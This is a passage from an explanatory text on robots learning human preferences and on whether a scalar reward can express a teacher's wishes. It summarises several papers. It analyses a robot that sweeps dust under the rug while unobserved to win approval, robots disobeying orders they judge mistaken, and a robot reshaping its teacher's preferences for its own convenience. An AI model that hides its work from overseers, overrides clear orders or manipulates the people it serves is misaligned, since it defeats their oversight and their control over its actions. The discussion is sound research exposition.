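The definition concerns what is best for the actual, uninformed teacher, and a small change to the story shows why. Suppose nothing has recorded the break-in, and Steve may never learn that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot moves. Knowing this may now matter more to him than keeping the robot. An informed Steve in the same situation would already know it wasn't Bill, so he would gain nothing from the picture and would tell the robot to hide. To get the right answer, the robot has to ask what the informed Steve would choose for the uninformed Steve.

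### Dust under the rug

The robot that could sweep dust under the rug doesn't know whether its teacher wants the flat to be clean or only to look clean because guests are coming.

Suppose the robot considers these two goals equally likely. If the teacher watches it sweep dust under the rug, they will criticise it nine times in ten if they want a clean flat and once in ten if they want a presentable one, and approve the rest of the time. If the teacher is out, they will come home to a tidy room and approve, whichever goal they have. The table counts approval as +1 and criticism as −1.

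| When the robot sweeps | Average reaction | Robot's confidence about the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| While the teacher watches | 0 | 90% |
| While the teacher is out | +1 | 50% |

A robot that wants approval therefore waits, whereas one that wants information sweeps while the teacher watches. Over the next ten cleanings, that information would let it use the right method nine times on average, compared with five if it had learned nothing. (If it can talk, it could also just ask.)

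Keeping track of what the teacher can see also helps the robot explain contradictory feedback. If a teacher praises a cleaning method one day and criticises it the next, they may have seen only the result the first time and the whole process the second. Averaging the two reactions would suggest that the teacher is indifferent, even though the second reaction may be the only informed one.

### Can a robot use a standard nobody can measure?

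No sensor can measure informed preferences, and a robot can never be certain that it has satisfied them. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this, but argue that using a measurable standard only shifts the difficulty to judging whether the standard is right. For example, a robot that minimises dust could get a perfect score by burning down the building. Someone would then have to notice that the standard was wrong, and the robot would have no reason to look for the mistake.

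This is a good reply to a designer who wants to give a household robot a fixed reward function, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to know which of two learning methods serves people better. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest judging possible experiments partly by how easy success will be to observe. Researchers can also use the simplified steps, where a score exists. But a method that does well under those conditions may still fail with a real teacher, and there is no agreed way to measure how badly.

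There may also be no definite answer to what a person would want if informed. Steve might give up on revenge if he understood why he wanted it, or decide against sending Bill to prison if he understood the effects of overcrowding. The robot might even save Steve's life by moving forward and crushing a butterfly that would otherwise distract him while he was driving the next day. Cederborg and Oudeyer reply that such unpredictable effects are a problem for any robot, whatever its goal, and that it can only make its best guess.

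That answers the butterfly case, where a fact exists but nobody knows it, but it doesn't fully answer the revenge case. What Steve would want after learning some psychology could depend on which ideas he learned first, so there may be no single answer for the robot to estimate. Cederborg and Oudeyer's definition applies only if the informed teacher has an opinion. This limit matters little for mugs, where a few ordinary facts usually settle the question, but it matters a lot when a robot is helping someone take revenge. The definition also protects other people only as far as the informed teacher cares about them, which is a serious gap for a self-driving car.

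A further objection is that informed preferences could justify ignoring a clear order, as they do in Steve's case. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this consequence. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when disobedience would benefit the person giving the orders. In their model, a person knows the reward function but sometimes gives bad orders, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants. They prove that, unless the person's orders are always the best possible, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better on average by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

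A robot with an incomplete model can do much worse. Suppose a teacher is soaking a stained mug and orders the robot to leave it in the sink. If the robot assumes that the teacher cares only about keeping the kitchen tidy and the mugs safe, it will conclude that the order is a mistake and put the mug in the cupboard, which is both tidier and safer. Milli and colleagues found that robots disobey too often when their models leave out something the person cares about, whereas irrelevant extra features make them more obedient. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should obey the first order it gets from nearly any person, so if it is inclined to refuse a first order, its model is probably incomplete.

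Cederborg points out that a robot that doesn't know everything its teacher cares about has a reason to follow orders that seem strange, but also has a reason not to if it may have misunderstood them. He suggests that when both are possible, the robot and the teacher try to find the source of the misunderstanding together.

Steve's robot could do this by telling him that the burglar is too tall to be Bill and offering to keep filming from its hiding place. Steve could then use that fact to decide for himself. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot can obey, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. They also asked people to rate robots' responses in written scenarios, such as an order to carry an overloaded crate. People put the most trust in refusals that offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a trolley. However, the simulated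 robots learn from a reward function with ten hand-weighted terms, so the designer still decides in advance how bad a refusal is compared with an accident.

There may not always be time to explain. If Steve's robot can receive his order but can't reply, it has to choose between obeying and hiding. If it follows the advice to err on the side of obedience, it could go out and be stolen. That would be a real loss, but Steve can buy another robot. Until robots understand their owners much better, occasional losses like this seem preferable to letting robots decide which clear orders to ignore, at least when obeying puts only the owner's property at risk.

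## Could any single number express what a teacher wants?

A designer may be unable to write the right reward function even though one exists. A robot can go wrong by adding up praise or by following a reward function written in the factory, but someone who knew the teacher's wishes perfectly might still be able to write them as a reward function. The claim that no such function exists is much stronger. If that were true, many of the methods described earlier, such as learning weights from a push, would have no correct function to find.

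### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue for a scalar reward in *Reward is enough*. One number can represent a weighted combination of aims, a trade-off between short-term and long-term results, or an attitude to risk. For example, a kitchen robot could earn 10 points for putting a mug in the cupboard and lose 1 for each second of clatter. A person can also supply the number after seeing the result, so the reward can reflect aims that nobody can define beforehand. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection.

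Sutton is one of the paper's four authors, but its main hypothesis is different. Under this hypothesis, maximising a reward in a rich enough environment would produce abilities such as perception and language. That could be true even if some goals had no reward function.

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences, which can differ in form and still mean the same thing. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the robot's best behaviour unchanged. Abel and Ho suggest that rewards get their meaning from the preferences they express. On this view, the question behind the reward hypothesis is whether some set of numbers would rank the robot's possible behaviours as the teacher would.

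### Five conditions on what the teacher wants

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a single number can express what a teacher wants. It starts with a person's preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between gambles that lead to different histories. The table lists the five conditions, each with an example of a teacher who breaks it.

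| Condition | What it requires | A teacher who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The teacher can compare any two outcomes, even if only to call them equally good. | Can't compare a broken heirloom with a missed birthday, and doesn't think them equally bad |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle. | Prefers the cupboard to the shelf, the shelf to the rack, and the rack to the cupboard |
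| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better. | Prefers the cupboard to the shelf, but prefers a coin toss between shelf and sink to one between cupboard and sink |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. | Won't accept any risk of scalding a child, however small, for a tidier kitchen |
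| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can't reverse the preference between two ways of continuing. It can only multiply its strength by a factor between 0 and 1. | Wants the plate on the upper shelf only if the mug went on the lower one |

As an example of continuity, a teacher might value the cupboard at 10, the shelf at 6 and a broken mug at −90. The shelf is then exactly as good as a gamble with a 96 per cent chance of the cupboard and a 4 per cent chance of a broken mug, because 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 6.

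The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a teacher's preferences meet them, each complete history can be assigned a number so that the teacher prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. A designer could turn these numbers into rewards by rewarding each step by the amount it changes the number. However, that reward might depend on everything that had happened since the robot was switched on.

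With the fifth condition, the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Researchers call this a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward matching the teacher's preferences exists if and only if all five conditions hold. The value of a step t followed by a history h is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount factor, which can vary from step to step.

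So if a teacher's wishes break only the fifth condition, a single number can still express them, but the robot may need a better memory to calculate that number. Only breaking one of the first four conditions is a reason to doubt that a single number can express what the teacher wants.

Psychologists have found many ways that people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that what someone wants is separate from how they pursue it. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does little to help a robot that can learn what its teacher wants only from the teacher's behaviour.

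### Two shelves and a forgetful robot

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already shown what can go wrong when a reward depends only on the robot's current state and action. They considered three ways of describing a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The teacher is equally happy with any policy in the set and unhappy with every other.
- An ordering of policies. The teacher might call some excellent, some tolerable and some terrible.
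- An ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of situations and actions. The teacher might prefer a slow, safe trip to the cupboard to a quick one past the baby.

For each kind of description, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

A kitchen example shows why. A robot puts away a mug and then a plate, placing each on the upper or lower shelf. The teacher wants them on different shelves and doesn't mind which goes where. When the robot picks up the plate, its state records only that it is holding a plate, not where the mug went.

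Let a and b be the rewards for putting the mug on the upper and lower shelves, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards for the plate. With a discount factor of γ, the four possible totals are as follows.

| Mug | Plate | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Lower | a + γd | Yes |
| Lower | Upper | b + γc | Yes |
| Upper | Upper | a + γc | No |
| Lower | Lower | b + γd | No |

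The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable arrangements are optimal, so each earns the highest possible total, V. The two unacceptable arrangements must then also add up to 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so each earns exactly V, and putting both things on the same shelf is therefore optimal too.

Even if one acceptable arrangement can score higher than the other, they can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If they did, their total would be higher too, but the two pairs always have equal totals.

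A designer could still get acceptable behaviour by giving 1 point for a mug on the upper shelf and 1 for a plate on the lower shelf. The robot would then use one good arrangement every time. But if someone else had put the mug on the lower shelf, the robot would put the plate beside it, because the reward gives no points for keeping the two apart.

Adding the mug's location to the state solves the problem. The robot can then distinguish "holding the plate, mug on the upper shelf" from "holding the plate, mug on the lower shelf", and the designer can give 1 point for putting the plate on the shelf without the mug and nothing for anything else. Both acceptable arrangements earn γ, and both unacceptable ones earn 0. Bowling and colleagues note that a 2022 follow-up study resolved the original counterexample similarly, by constructing a richer state.

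A single number could therefore express this teacher's wish, as long as the robot remembered the mug or looked at the shelf. Remembering everything can take a lot of memory, since there are 1,024 ways to put ten different things on two shelves. But a robot rarely needs the whole record, and here it needs to know only where the mug is.

### How common are these failures?

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. In general, the more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express. These failures therefore also occur outside carefully constructed puzzles. But people don't choose what they want at random, so the experiment can't show how often the failures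 occur in a home.

Some failures disappear if the reward only has to lead the robot to an acceptable arrangement. Suppose the teacher accepts any arrangement except both things on the lower shelf. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable arrangements exactly equal and the fourth worse. But a reward of 1 for each thing on the upper shelf, without discounting, gives the acceptable arrangements 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. The robot will always put both things on the upper shelf, which the teacher accepts.

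The researchers also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function in a known environment, or showing that none exists. The method requires a full description of the task, such as a list of every acceptable policy, which a robot learning from frowns and remarks doesn't have. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that one reward function will suit every kitchen, even if all its customers want the same thing.

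### Keeping several numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argued, in reply to Silver and colleagues, that a robot should keep separate scores for separate aims. One of their objections is that combining the scores in a weighted sum can exclude a reasonable compromise between the aims.

| Method | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
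| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

If speed has a weight of w and quietness a weight of 1 − w, the fast method scores 10w, the gentle one 10(1 − w) and the moderate one 4. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights will make the robot use the moderate method. But a teacher who judges each evening by its worse score would choose the moderate method, because its worse score is 4 and the other two methods' is 0.

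This is a good objection to weighted sums, but the worse of two scores is also a single number. The robot could receive that number as a reward at the end of the job if it kept track of how fast and how quiet it had been.

Separate scores also don't determine what the robot should do. It has to choose one way to clear the table, and the scores alone don't show whether "10 and 0" is better than "4 and 4". Vamplew and colleagues accept that the robot needs a further rule for trading the scores off. If the choices it makes under that rule meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the robot will act as if it were maximising one number. The teacher's wishes must therefore break at least one of those conditions for several numbers to express more than one number can.

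#### A limit on the average

Suppose a teacher wants the washing-up done quickly but will accept an average of no more than one breakage per hundred jobs. The careful method never breaks anything, and the fast method breaks something in 2 per cent of jobs. If the robot must always use the same method, the teacher prefers the careful one. But using each method for a random half of the jobs breaks something in only 1 per cent and is faster than always being careful, so the teacher prefers this mixture. This violates independence, because mixing each method equally with the careful one reverses the teacher's preference, even though mixing the careful method with itself changes nothing.

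No scalar reward can make the half-and-half mixture the only best policy. If one method earns more on average, the robot should always use it. If the two earn the same, every mixture is equally good.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things often have goals like this, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit. They concede that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a scalar reward. Their objection concerns drives that act as limits, where more is not always better.

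Two scores can describe the shelf task without adding memory. One counts the things on the upper shelf and the other counts those on the lower shelf, and the robot must get at least 1 on each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, meaning those that involve no chance. But a robot that tosses a coin for each object will average 1 on both scores and still put the mug and plate on the same shelf half the time. This teacher cares about each arrangement, so memory is the better solution.

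Whether a breakage limit is irrational depends on which kinds of randomness the independence axiom should cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to chance in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices. Under this narrower version, a preference for varied behaviour can be consistent with the theory. In a home, though, a teacher is more likely to care about the mugs that actually break than about an average over imagined jobs.

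#### Safety before everything

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a teacher who breaks continuity by considering one outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it. They prove that such preferences need two numbers, which the robot compares in order. The robot first chooses the plan with the lowest chance of the bad outcome, and considers the ordinary reward only when those chances are equal.

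Suppose the robot can take a mug to the cupboard, which is worth 10 but carries a one-in-a-million chance of scalding a child, or to the shelf, which is worth 6 and carries no risk. This teacher wants the shelf. If a single number combines these values with a penalty of 1,000,000 for a scald, the cupboard is worth about 9, so the robot would choose it. A larger penalty would fix this case, but whatever the penalty, the robot would still accept some smaller risk.

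Ranked numbers have an advantage over limits on averages because, under mild assumptions, there is always a policy that makes no random choices and is best from every starting situation. But almost everything in a kitchen carries some tiny risk. A robot that strictly ranked safety first might never carry a hot drink, and it would rarely get as far as considering where mugs belong.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that aims that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon, and that one number may be enough in a known, fixed environment. For example, if ordinary rewards run from 0 to 10 and any two plans with different risks have risks at least one in a thousand apart, a penalty above 10,000 always makes the safer plan score higher.

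#### Outcomes the teacher can't compare

Completeness is harder to defend as a rule for real people. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that can't be compared. Hamidi and Deacon use evolution as an example, because species that survive in different ways have no overall ranking. Evolution is little evidence of what a person wants from a robot, but the teacher with the heirloom and the birthday present has the same kind of gap in their preferences.

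If the robot has only one number for each outcome, it has to treat one outcome as better or both as equal, although the teacher believes neither. Separate scores would at least show that each outcome is better in one respect. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that a robot should return a decision to a person when it is too uncertain about the trade-off. If the robot can't wait for an answer, it must choose, but it shouldn't treat its own choice as evidence of what the teacher prefers.

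Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that scalar Markov rewards can't express some tasks with several objectives, some that involve avoiding risk, and some "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. Despite the title, their mathematics is compatible with that of Bowling and colleagues. The two groups disagree about whether a wish that breaks one of the five conditions is still a proper goal. For a household robot, it seems reasonable to say that it is, because a teacher who can't rank two losses still wants the robot to avoid both.

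Keeping separate scores can be useful even when one number would do. A robot that records speed and quietness separately can explain that it was noisy because it gave speed more weight, and its teacher can then change the weight. But Abel and Ho point out that a single Markov reward makes planning much easier, while most of the more expressive alternatives make it harder or require different methods. A robot could get much of both benefits by storing the scores separately and combining them only when it has to act.

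### When the teacher changes their mind

The theorems concern one fixed set of preferences, but a teacher's wishes can change during months of teaching. One reward function can still handle some of these changes. If the teacher wants mugs on the shelf when guests are coming and in the cupboard otherwise, the robot can record in its state whether guests are coming and keep the same reward function. Hamidi and Deacon make the same point about drives whose importance depends on context.

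An unexpected change in what the teacher cares about is harder to express with a single number. Suppose the fast way of clearing the table scores 10 for speed and 2 for quietness, and the gentle way scores 3 for speed and 9 for quietness. If a new baby arrives, the teacher might start to care more about quietness than speed.

| Method | Before the baby (speed 0.7, quiet 0.3) | After the baby (speed 0.2, quiet 0.8) |
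|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Gentle | 4.8 | 7.8 |

A robot that kept the separate scores can switch to the gentle method as soon as it learns the new weights, while one that stored only 7.6 and 4.8 has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues count this as a major advantage of separate scores, but it helps only if the robot was measuring noise before anyone cared about it.

The robot also has to notice the change. Suppose it is 99.99 per cent sure that mugs go in the cupboard, and its teacher's reactions are right 90 per cent of the time. If it assumes that the teacher's wishes never change, two criticisms of the cupboard lower its confidence only to about 99.2 per cent. If it allows a 5 per cent chance that the teacher has changed their mind since last week, the same two criticisms lower its confidence to 19 per cent.

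The robot shouldn't mistake a rising standard for a changed preference, though. A teacher who used to praise the draining board and now criticises it may simply expect more from a practised robot. Comparing the teacher's feedback on two places at about the same time can help distinguish the two. If the teacher still prefers the cupboard to the draining board, their standard has probably risen, but if they now prefer the draining board, their preference has changed.

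Even a robot that detects every change in a teacher's wishes needs to know which wishes to serve. Suppose a teacher asks it in the morning to keep the biscuits out of reach, and in the evening orders it to bring them. A reward function could represent each wish, but neither function would determine which wish should count. If the teacher would side with their morning self on reflection, that informed preference may settle the matter, but they may also have no settled view.

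Adding up approval over the whole period would be a poor way to decide, because the robot could gain by changing the teacher's preferences. It might make the cupboard awkward to use until the teacher preferred the shelf, which is easier for the robot to reach. The new preference would be real and the robot would satisfy it, but the teacher did not ask for that when buying the robot.
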